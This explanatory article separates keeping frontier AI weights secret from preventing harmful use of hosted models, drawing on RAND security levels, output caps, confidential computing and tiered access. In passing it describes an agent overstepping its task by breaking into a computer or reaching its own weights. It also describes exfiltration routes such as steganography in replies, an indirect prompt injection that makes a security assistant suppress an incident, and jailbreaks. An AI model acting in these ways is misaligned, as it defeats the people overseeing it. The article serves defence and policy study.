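# Keeping AI Model Weights Secret and Keeping AI Models Safely Used: Two Different Security Objectives

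## What are the two objectives?

A company that trains a frontier AI model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, often keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it. A thief could break into the servers, copy the file that holds the model and run the copy elsewhere, or a paying customer could log in with a valid password and get the model to help with a fraud. In the first case, the company loses control of its model. In the second, it loses nothing and no secrets leak, but its model has been used in a crime.

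The theft defeats weight confidentiality, the objective that nobody obtains an unauthorized copy of the model's weights. The fraud defeats a separate objective, safe use, which requires that nobody causes serious harm with a model that the developer still holds, and that the model does not cause such harm by its own actions. Both objectives are called AI security, so it is easy to mistake work on one for work on the other.

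### Using a model without holding it

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts using enormous quantities of text and other data, and they store what the model can do. In its report on protecting weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, wrote that those of a frontier model take up terabytes. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated that it costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. The thief still needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the structure that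 the weights fit into, though RAND thought the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A customer can use a model without having its weights. The customer's software sends a request to the developer's application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers run the model and send back the output. A hosted model is one that outsiders can reach only through an API or an app. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat apps and APIs, to full publication of weights, data and code. The step on this scale that matters for the two objectives is making the weights downloadable. After that, as RAND pointed out, guarding any particular copy has no value,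 and the developer can no longer supervise what people do with the model.

The idea that someone may use a thing without being able to read it is much older than AI. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, described systems that let a file's owner distinguish between permission to read the file and permission to execute it as a program. It also described the "protected subsystem", a bundle of programs and data in which only the bundle's own programs touch the data, and outsiders can only call those programs at fixed entry points. An API in front of a set of weights is a protected subsystem in this sense. RAND judged weights feasible to protect because most uses of a model do not require free read access to them. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted a weakness in this kind of protection, that a person who can only ask statistical questions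 about hidden data may still work out some of it. In AI, the equivalent is model extraction, where an attacker infers some or all of a model's weights from its answers.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security is conventionally divided into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) reported that specialists already found this division useful, in terms of unauthorized release, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, which Ross and Swanson (2004) wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the modern terms for US federal agencies. Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access to information and its disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction.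 Availability is lost when something disrupts access to information or the use of a system. NIST's glossary entry for *security objective* consists only of these three terms.

Keeping weights confidential is an ordinary case of preventing unauthorized disclosure, because the weights are information and an unauthorized copy discloses them. Apart from the size of the file, the problem would have been familiar to a security engineer in 1975. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies attempts to obtain a model's weights as privacy compromises, along with attempts to obtain its training data.

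The fraudster's request passes the same three tests, because he read no information he was not allowed to read, altered none, and interrupted nobody else's service. The system did its job by taking a request from a valid account and returning an output. The harm comes from what the output can be used for, which rules about who may read, alter or interrupt do not cover. Safe use is a requirement on what an authorized service does, so it is a separate objective rather than a fourth item that earlier writers left off the list.

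For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth entry, "misuse enablement", which covers only part of safe use. It is a class of attack in which someone deliberately gets round the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to defeat the model's safeguards. It does not cover a customer whose harmful request meets no restriction, because that customer has not circumvented anything. The catalogue also leaves out owners who put the model to bad use, since the restrictions are their own, and failures that involve no adversary, such as damage a model does in the course of an honest task.

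A better objection is that Saltzer and Schroeder's older definitions can be read to make safe use part of confidentiality, though this reading doesn't help a developer in practice. They placed "unauthorized use of a proprietary program" under information release, and by "unauthorized" they meant contrary to the desire of whoever controls the information. The developer doesn't want the fraud, so the fraudster's use would be unauthorized too. But access controls only decide who may call the program, not which of a permitted caller's requests are harmful. Two customers can send the same question about a toxin, one to treat patients and the other to poison somebody, and passwords and file permissions can't distinguish between them.

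Safe use is harder to separate from integrity. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that helps a company's security staff sort alerts by severity. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves. If the assistant follows them, it may downgrade a serious incident and never pass it to a human analyst, although nobody has stolen a password or changed a database. Vassilev and colleagues would count this as an integrity violation because the system performs against its purpose, but they also list the technique, indirect prompt injection, under availability and privacy. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, includes the complaint that such overlaps make the catalogue less useful to practitioners. Integrity held in this example if it means only that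 nobody has tampered with the stored weights and code, but it failed if it means that the system behaves as its operator intends. That wider definition covers a good part of safe use.

### The objectives side by side

| | Weight confidentiality | Safe use |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection? | The weights, wherever a copy exists | The people and systems that a hosted model's outputs or actions could harm |
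| From whom? | Anyone who would take a copy, outsider or insider | Anyone who can send the model requests or put text in front of it, the developer included, and the model itself when it acts as an agent |
| What counts as failure? | An unauthorized copy exists, even if nobody has run it yet | The model contributes to serious harm, even if everyone involved had a valid account |
| Can the developer undo a failure? | No: nobody can recall the copy | In part: the developer can close the account and change the safeguards, but harm already done remains |
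| What would show success? | Tests of every known route to the weights, and no sign of a copy elsewhere | Low success rates in attempted misuse, and monitoring of real use |

The fourth row needs some care. Bengio and colleagues contrast the host of a closed model, who can roll out a fix to every user at once, with the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot take back what people have downloaded. Platforms can delist the files, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find another copy. The same is true of stolen weights, and Bengio and colleagues add that a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressure that gives a legitimate developer reason to deploy a model safely. In February 2026, they put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a stolen model soon loses most of its advantage over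 what anyone can download, although it remains just as capable of harm.

Failures of safe use are easier to stop than to reverse. Closing an account prevents the customer's next harmful request but doesn't remove a working recipe the customer has already saved. Saltzer and Schroeder described keeping some control over information after its release as "putting strings on information", and found that systems that could do it were rare and incomplete. A single bad output can be as irrecoverable as a stolen file, but a thief who has the whole model can keep producing such outputs for as long as he can pay for the computing power.

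Both objectives are negative requirements, which Saltzer and Schroeder explained are hard to prove because one would have to show that somebody had anticipated every possible threat. A clean record is weak evidence that weights have stayed secret, because copying a file leaves the original in place. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks, classes model extraction among those that compromise confidentiality while the system functions normally. The size of the weights does help the defender, since RAND noted that terabytes of weights are easier to monitor than a small file would be. Size doesn't help in the same way with detecting harmful answers, because one may be a single page of text among millions of harmless pages.

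Evidence about safe use comes as rates, because a model can give different outputs to the same prompt and a single successful or failed attack does not establish much. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to report what the attacker was able to do, what behaviour resulted, how often and under what conditions it occurred, and which purpose of the system it defeated. They also warn that not every model error is a security failure, so someone has to define which behaviours count before testing starts. A developer guarding weights can mostly skip this step, since a full copy has either left the developer's control or it hasn't, whereas people can disagree much more about what counts as "serious harm" in the definition of safe use.

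### Two meanings of "authorized access"

The phrase "authorized access to the model" covers two different permissions. One is permission to query the model, which means sending it inputs and receiving outputs. The other is permission to handle the weights, which means reading, copying, moving or changing the file. A customer has only the first, an engineer who looks after the storage systems may have only the second, and some employees have both.

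The rightful holder of either permission can abuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of shared, remotely accessed computers is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. Safe use fails when a customer abuses permission to query the model, and weight confidentiality fails when an engineer with permission to handle the weights carries out a copy. Login checks can work perfectly in both cases. A developer who promises to prevent "unauthorized access" has therefore not addressed dishonest customers or made clear whether the promise concerns stolen passwords or stolen weights.

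Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data, does not fit neatly into this scheme. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, which changes the weights of a version of the model without letting the customer see or copy them. This can still endanger safe use, and Vassilev and colleagues include fine-tuning among the ways to get around a model's restrictions.

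### Who can cause harm through a hosted model

Customers are the most obvious group who might misuse a model. People who have stolen a customer's credentials might too, and they look like customers to the developer's systems. Conventional account security supports safe use in this case, because keeping these people out also prevents them from misusing the model. Employees can also misuse a model, and they may have access to versions without the safeguards that apply to customers.

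The developer could also decide, as a matter of policy, to use its own model for harm, and it can switch off any safeguard that it runs itself. Keeping the weights perfectly secret would not prevent this. The restraints have to come from outside, through the law, customers and the company's concern for its reputation.

Some attackers never log in themselves but act through the valid account of an honest user. In the security assistant example, the attacker only had to leave a document where the assistant would find it. Vassilev and colleagues trace this weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved web page can work as a command. Allahbakhsh and colleagues compare the result to the "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

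Finally, harm may occur without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent can go beyond its instructions while pursuing a task given in good faith, for instance by breaking into a computer that blocks its progress. Screening customers does not prevent this. The risk depends on which tools and credentials the agent holds, and if those include access to the servers that store its own weights, the agent could defeat either objective.

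## What does it take to keep model weights from being copied?

A model's weights are easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. RAND pointed out that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture and that much of the training data comes from public sources. But nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, and sending them anywhere takes a noticeable amount of time. Customers don't need a copy, and most employees need only the model's outputs or the result of a calculation on the weights.

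Model weights are hard to protect because a thief needs only one route to them. RAND warned that heavy spending against one kind of attack, such as malicious code, doesn't make up for weak defences against another, such as a break-in at the data centre. Guarding one copy well also doesn't help if another copy is badly guarded. The list of recommended measures is therefore long. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, put the number at 167 in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The measures fall into five security levels, from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

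| Level | Where the weights may be | Limit on outgoing data | Independent layers of defence | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly with standard cloud providers | None | No requirement | May be one person |
| SL2 | Servers only, never laptops | None | No requirement | Qualified staff on call at all hours |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | For staff who run their own code on the weights: for example, under 1% of the weights' size a year | 2 | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger |
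| SL4 | Physically separate setups with few, managed connections | For every connection, enforced in hardware: for example, 5% of the weights' size a year | 4 | About 100 people or more |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof hardware | 50 GB a month in total from the isolated network | 8 | As SL4, plus a team that hunts for unknown software flaws |

A layer counts as independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed. The number of independent layers rises because the strongest attackers have a stock of zero-days (software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about) and can expect to get through several layers.

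### Copies and encryption

Security staff can only guard the copies they know about. At SL2, the developer keeps weights off personal devices and searches its network for stray copies. At SL3, researchers can no longer make extra copies themselves. The developer can still duplicate a model, for instance to set up a new data centre, but several people must approve each case, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

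At SL1, RAND asks for a best effort at encrypting the weights with keys of at least 128 bits. SL2 raises this to 256 bits and puts the keys in a separate management system, so that someone who copies only the stored file can't use it. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder already on the server can copy them then. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that the vast majority of systems had this weakness. Fixing it requires different hardware, which RAND adds at SL4.

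### Interfaces that never return weights

Nevo used a calculation to explain why the number of people who can read the weights matters. Suppose a chief executive is 98% confident of each of 50 employees. The chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the risk that somebody leaks the model is almost two-thirds. The 98% figure is only an illustration, and the calculation treats the employees as independent of one another. At 99.9% confidence in each, the risk falls to about 5%. But Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously, and with 200 people at 98%, a leak is close to certain.

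Limiting access to the weights to ten people would stop much legitimate work, because the people who now have access train the model, maintain its infrastructure and study how it functions. Some experts RAND consulted said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND avoids the problem at SL3 by removing direct read access for everyone, including authorized staff, and letting staff work through interfaces that make copying hard.

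One kind of interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers can send text and receive tokens. Researchers who train the model further can use one function to run inputs through the model and get the final layer's results, and another to pass correction signals (gradients) backwards from the final layer to the inputs, and neither function returns any weights.

Such functions need careful design. If a function returns one weight, chosen by its position, an engineer could call it repeatedly until they had every weight. RAND also warns about letting staff choose any loss function (the score that training tries to reduce), because a suitably chosen one can reveal the weights a little at a time. Many popular tools for debugging and interpretability research rely on full access to the weights, so they fail the SL3 requirement. To reach SL3, a developer has to rebuild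 part of its research software, which probably costs more than the encryption. At SL4, the interface moves onto simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code.

RAND would also let some staff run any code, provided that the server limits how much data it returns or that they work in an isolated room. As a guide, it suggests that at most 100 people have the restricted-output access, 50 have access to an isolated network, and 20 can make copies.

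### Approval by several people, and insiders

An attacker who can't get weights through an interface may try to change the interface. SL3 therefore requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no override. SL4 adds a delay, such as 24 hours. Without it, someone who had taken over two employees' computers overnight could propose a change from one and approve it from the other before anyone came to work. Similar rules govern physical access: at SL4, no individual or pair can reach the protected machines without further approval, and at SL5, nobody works on them alone.

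RAND did not include dishonest employees among the attackers SL2 is designed to stop, although it called them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, with background checks for all employees, repeat screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. In support, RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This suggests reporting is worth encouraging, but a study of convictions can't show how often colleagues notice worrying behaviour in people who are never caught.

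Vetting at SL4 draws on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses to vet people who work with nuclear weapons, and extends to investors, who could pressure the company. By SL5 the company provides guards and counterintelligence support for key staff, since even an honest employee may give in to extortion. These measures also work against outsiders, because an intruder with an employee's stolen credentials can do only what that employee could.

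### How much data may leave?

Unlike most security measures, a cap on outgoing data works even against attacks nobody has thought of. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through its connections, whatever method they used. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) ranks upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. How well a cap works depends on what it counts, as RAND's illustrative figures show when applied to a 1 TB model.

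RAND's SL3 example is a server that lets researchers upload any code but returns at most 400 KB of results an hour. That is about 111 bytes a second, roughly nine times RAND's estimate of how fast a person can read. Over a year it comes to 3.5 GB, or 0.35% of the model. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month and setting a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50.

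| Who is taking data | Data out in a year | Time to take 1 TB | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | About 285 years | About 29 years |
| One researcher at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1,000 months | 100 months |
| 50 colluding researchers at 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models work reasonably well at 4 bits, which cuts the size to a quarter. Many frontier models are also "mixtures of experts", in which different parts of the model handle different inputs, and some of these parts may be useful alone. RAND therefore advises assuming that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a more extreme example, in which a thief takes a quarter of the bits from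 one-eighth of the model, or a thirty-second of the original. For a 1 TB model that is about 31 GB, which the 50 researchers could remove in less than three weeks. A limit based on today's compression methods will be too loose if somebody discovers a better one.

A quota of 1 GB a month per researcher gives little protection when many researchers have one. One researcher would need 83 years to copy a 1 TB model, but 50 could together copy 600 GB in a year. RAND's guideline for this kind of access is a total of less than 1% of the weights' size a year, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model, so 50 full quotas would exceed it sixty times over. One intruder with 50 sets of stolen credentials could take as much as 50 colluding employees. The developer therefore has to cap the total across all accounts and track it over months.

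SL4 extends the limit to every connection, including those that serve customers, and enforces it physically, for instance with low-bandwidth cables. Under RAND's example limit of 5% of the model's size per year, a 1 TB model could send out 50 GB a year. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of text a day, or 12.5 GB, which would use up that allowance within four days. RAND applies the limit to each protected setup, and a developer may run many of them, but a thief with access to several could combine their output. RAND reported a heated debate among its experts, some of whom thought output limits extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The limits do seem useful for researchers who need only a few numbers back from a calculation, but on a mass-market chatbot, a plain cap tight enough to stop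 theft would also stop the service.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* uses the fact that ordinary language compresses far better than weights do, so a developer who compresses outgoing text can lower the cap on outgoing data without cutting off customers. The paper also sketches a stricter arrangement in which a weaker "gateway" model writes all the replies to customers. The gateway sends questions to the most capable model, which answers in a strictly limited number of bits.

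Another approach checks what the outgoing data contains. An attacker who controls a server that runs the model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies (steganography). Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking that the replies are ones the model would have produced without tampering. Because a model's output also varies a little for legitimate reasons, they characterised those sources of variation and built estimators for them. They tested the method on open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters and claim strong protection with minimal overhead. The guarantee depends on the trust assumptions they specify, and the tests don't cover models of frontier size. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with a family of statistical tests whose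 false-alarm guarantees hold however long the monitoring goes on. Defenders need this because a conventional test repeated every day will eventually raise an alarm by chance.

### Isolated networks

Some researchers need to read large parts of the weights freely, which neither a reviewed function nor a small quota allows. For this work, SL3 permits a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room that people may not enter or leave with storage devices. Engineers can run anything there because they can carry out very little data in their memory or handwritten notes. RAND cautions that it may become harder over time to be sure that nobody is carrying anything digital.

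At SL5, training and much of the research normally take place on the isolated network. Data rarely leaves it, and several people review each transfer. The limit of 50 GB a month would still let out as much data as a whole 1 TB model in 20 months. The protection comes mainly from the review and from the capacity of the approved storage devices, which must hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

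### Confidential computing

A model that serves customers has to run on a connected server. Confidential computing is meant to protect it there by keeping data encrypted or otherwise shielded while a processor works on it. The weights arrive encrypted. A protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, holds the decryption key and runs only code with an approved signature. That code decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and sends out the reply. Before releasing any key, the owner can require attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software it has loaded. The cloud company's administrators should then be unable to read the weights, even though they control the machine.

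RAND put this at SL4, and its experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the strategic next step, though in mid-2024 they considered it not yet ready for production. RAND said that in a proper implementation, the hardware must generate the key inside the protected area and keep it there, the approved code must be unable to output anything except the model's response, and the protected area must resist physical attack. It noted that existing implementations on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, did not meet the physical-attack requirement.

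How much protection slows a model used to be an open question, and two sets of measurements from 2026 give quite different answers. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100, with and without protection. The protected server took 21.8% longer to begin answering with the smaller model and 27.8% longer with the larger. Total output fell by about 15% and 17.5%. The paper reports these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected figure, which shows how much extra hardware a developer would need to serve the same customers.

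Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that protection reduces performance on the newer B200 by only 1 to 3% when the software is well configured, but by 30 to 40% with standard software. They traced most of the difference to the instructions that the main processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a synthetic test that sent 181 separate instructions for every step of text generation, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection, but only 1.04 times as long after they bundled the instructions so that the GPU could replay them as a unit. Training on eight GPUs still lost 10 to 13% of its performance because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

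The papers used different chips, models and software, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress between chip generations. Asad and Grunseid also work for Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in a low figure. Still, if tuning can bring the loss down to a few per cent, that loss is no longer a good reason to leave a frontier model's weights unprotected while the model runs.

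Neither paper tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid take the security guarantee as given, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, switched off. Sources also disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that the GPU controls who may read its memory but stores the contents unencrypted, so someone with physical access might get round the controls. RAND's remark about physical attacks is closer to the *CloakLM* account, but it concerned the older H100. A developer relying on the technology would want evidence from someone who had tried to break the protection on the chips it uses.

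Jain and colleagues offer CloakLM, a software defense for the same weak point. Standard software places weights in GPU memory in large, orderly blocks, which helps anyone with a raw memory dump reassemble the model. CloakLM scatters the blocks and periodically rearranges them, while the model's software keeps track of their locations. On models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, it caused no measurable slowdown in normal running, though each rearrangement took about 1.5 to 3 seconds. In one test, the researchers could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model from undefended memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time. They describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and an attacker who takes over the server's operating system can defeat CloakLM.

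Nevo warned Rodriguez and Harris against treating confidential computing as a complete solution. It doesn't stop someone from reconstructing a model from its answers or tampering with the hardware before delivery. Without extra work, it is weak against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use. The developer still has to trust whoever approves the signed code. Confidential computing also does nothing to keep use of the model safe, because harmful answers leave the protected area the same way harmless ones do.

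### Why SL5 was out of reach in 2024

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Isolation addresses this problem for training and research, but a fully isolated model cannot serve customers. RAND therefore exempted production use from full isolation and called for it to run on a kind of hardware that it said still had to be developed.

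The template for that hardware is the hardware security module, a sealed device that holds an organisation's most sensitive cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. RAND wanted a version large and fast enough to hold the weights and to run and fine-tune the model, with circuits incapable of outputting the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. It also listed problems a designer would have to solve, including how many such devices could share one model, whether a developer could copy weights between them to meet rising demand, and how to stop the weights from leaking through gradients and answers.

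The exemption therefore did not make SL5 easier for a hosted model. Because the special modules did not exist, no developer could have served customers at SL5 in 2024, however much it spent. Other requirements also made SL5 hard to reach, including formally verified hardware for the critical components and suppliers vetted by or for the national security community. RAND expected developers to need that community's help. SL5 also puts secrecy ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

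The top of the scale is an untested boundary. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND therefore defines SL5 modestly, as a system that one "could plausibly" claim thwarts most of these operations.

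### How do developers test weight security?

The main test of a system's security is to have skilled people look for a way in, because no inspection can prove that there isn't one. At SL1 the company's own staff review its security at least once a year. At SL2 an accredited outside firm conducts a penetration test, which is an authorized attempt to break in. By SL3 the testing is continuous, and an elite outside team gets the system's design, its source code and a set of employee credentials, so it can also act as an insider. The team tests each independent layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of one as a failure of the whole system, even if the other layers would have stopped the attack.

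SL4 adds tests that attempt to steal the weights from within. The developer places software inside the protected setup that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the isolation is flawed. A human team also starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for more inventive ways to get information out. These tests assume that the intruder has already got in, which is sensible when the expected attacker can exploit unknown software flaws.

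The result of a security red-team test depends heavily on who does it. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a short test by a weak team mainly produces false confidence. A company can't hire a team with a state's resources, but it can partly compensate by giving the testers advantages. They might start with full documentation and the access that stolen credentials would provide, or get a few cards that each let them skip one obstacle, as if they had a zero-day exploit for it. Nevo also noted that AI researchers now use "red-teaming" for tests of what a model can do. A developer that reports extensive red-teaming may mean only those tests, which don't show whether anyone can steal the weights.

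Even good testing finds ways the weights could be stolen, not thefts that have already happened. A developer can discover a theft only by noticing the copying or seeing the copy in use, and a careful thief will hide both. The SolarWinds attack shows how long a capable intruder can stay hidden. Starting in 2019, a group that investigators linked to Russian foreign intelligence put a backdoor into software updates that 18,000 organisations installed, and used it in more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the security firm FireEye. The intruders had about 14 months of undetected access, by the estimate Nevo gave.

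Fifty accounts at 1 GB a month each would let out 700 GB in 14 months, which by that figure is seven times what a thief might need from a 1 TB model. An output limit gains time, but that only helps if someone discovers the theft before it is complete. RAND therefore pairs the limits with monitoring. At SL3 it recommends decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when opened, though it notes that many experts think decoys don't work. At SL4, one-way hardware connections carry the logs to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also studies forensic watermarks, which are marks in the weights that identify a stolen copy. They can help prove a theft once the copy turns up, but if the thief uses the model privately, others may never get to examine it.

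### Where do developers stand in 2026?

A developer's security level may be claimed, audited or unknown. A claimed level is based on the developer's own statement. A level counts as audited if an independent team has tested it and outsiders can examine the scope and findings of the tests. RAND said its levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so "SL3" in a company's document doesn't refer to a certificate, and the company may have replaced measures on RAND's list with its own.

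Most of the evidence describes the industry as a whole. In 2024 Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that AI companies were working towards central control of all copies but had not comprehensively achieved it. Companies may have changed a lot since then. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the work that more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society thought most important. Implementing confidential computing came fourth, protocols for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. The agenda describes the module as something to "design and build", which suggests that this missing piece of SL5 had still not been built. Jain and colleagues add that most inference runs without confidential computing, though they mean AI services in general, not the leading developers in particular.

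The ranking of audit protocols is the most telling item, because it implies that outsiders still lacked an agreed way to check a company's claims. Specifications for top-tier security red-teaming are the agenda's second most cost-effective priority. The agenda has a conflict of interest, since three of its writers, including the lead author, work for Irregular, a firm that sells such tests and audits, as Gekker and colleagues disclose. RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias, and the priorities came from the wider group of experts, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop.

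This evidence doesn't establish an audited security level for any named developer. Individual measures are somewhat easier to find in public documents. For example, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites a 2025 document by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on limiting outgoing data. Expressing interest in a measure publicly is weaker evidence than claiming to have installed it, and even that claim doesn't show that the total data allowed out is low enough or that the limit covers every connection. Until a developer publishes independent findings, the fair entry for its overall level is "unknown", even if its security is excellent.

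Secrecy is partly justified, since RAND tells developers at SL4 to treat details of their weight-security system as sensitive. Without helping a thief, an auditor could still publish which class of attacker the testers imitated, whether they had employee credentials, whether they examined every environment that holds a copy of the weights, and when they did the work. The date matters because each new data centre, research tool or customer interface can open a route that the last test did not cover.

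## What does it take to prevent harmful use of a model its developer still holds?

Harmful use is harder to define than theft because the same request can be part of a crime or somebody's job. The developer has to prevent harmful use while keeping the model useful to everyone else.

In biology, harmful and legitimate requests can be hard to tell apart. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples and warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

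Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits some, such as requests for help with ransomware, because they offer far more to attackers than to defenders. It intends to allow benign requests, such as fixing a known flaw. The other two categories are high-risk and low-risk "dual-use" work. High-risk work includes writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Professional testers do this every day with permission from the company they are testing. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and who authorized it, and a prompt is poor evidence of either because anyone can claim to have permission.

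Anthropic handles this uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. It allows only requests that look very clearly safe, deliberately blocking some that are probably harmless. A wider margin prevents more misuse but also blocks more requests from honest customers, so the developer has to choose how many customers it is willing to turn away.

### Accounts and levels of access

A request gives a developer little information about the person who sent it. The developer can therefore check who people are and what they do, and offer those it has checked a version of the model with fewer restrictions. This is called tiered access.

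OpenAI gave users different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra, which it released to the public in September 2026. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the general version helped with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked exploit creation. A small group of testers got the advanced capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them through Daybreak, its programme for approved security professionals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the programme's two tiers.

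| Level of access | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk | Astra, with refusals of a broader range of cyber requests |
| General | Other customers | Astra for defensive tasks, but not exploit creation |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, for finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to incidents; Astra's advanced cyber work to follow |
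| Daybreak Red | Approved security researchers | Models trained for cybersecurity, for authorized testing and for checking whether exploits work |
| Astra testers | A small group | Astra's advanced cyber capabilities from the start |

Daybreak members must verify their identity and meet account-security requirements, and OpenAI monitors their activity, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*. Vetting members can't guarantee that a particular job is authorized, since an approved tester may still attack a system without its owner's permission.

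It is not entirely clear which safeguards OpenAI removes for approved users. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as having safeguards tailored to authorized defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described it as access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Both descriptions would be accurate if OpenAI switched off the automated filters for these users but kept the model's trained refusals and the monitoring. Anyone judging the tier's risk would need to know which of these safeguards remain.

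The case for tiers is that a single setting for everyone would either keep blocking defenders' work or let attackers do the same things. Axios reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

### Trained refusals

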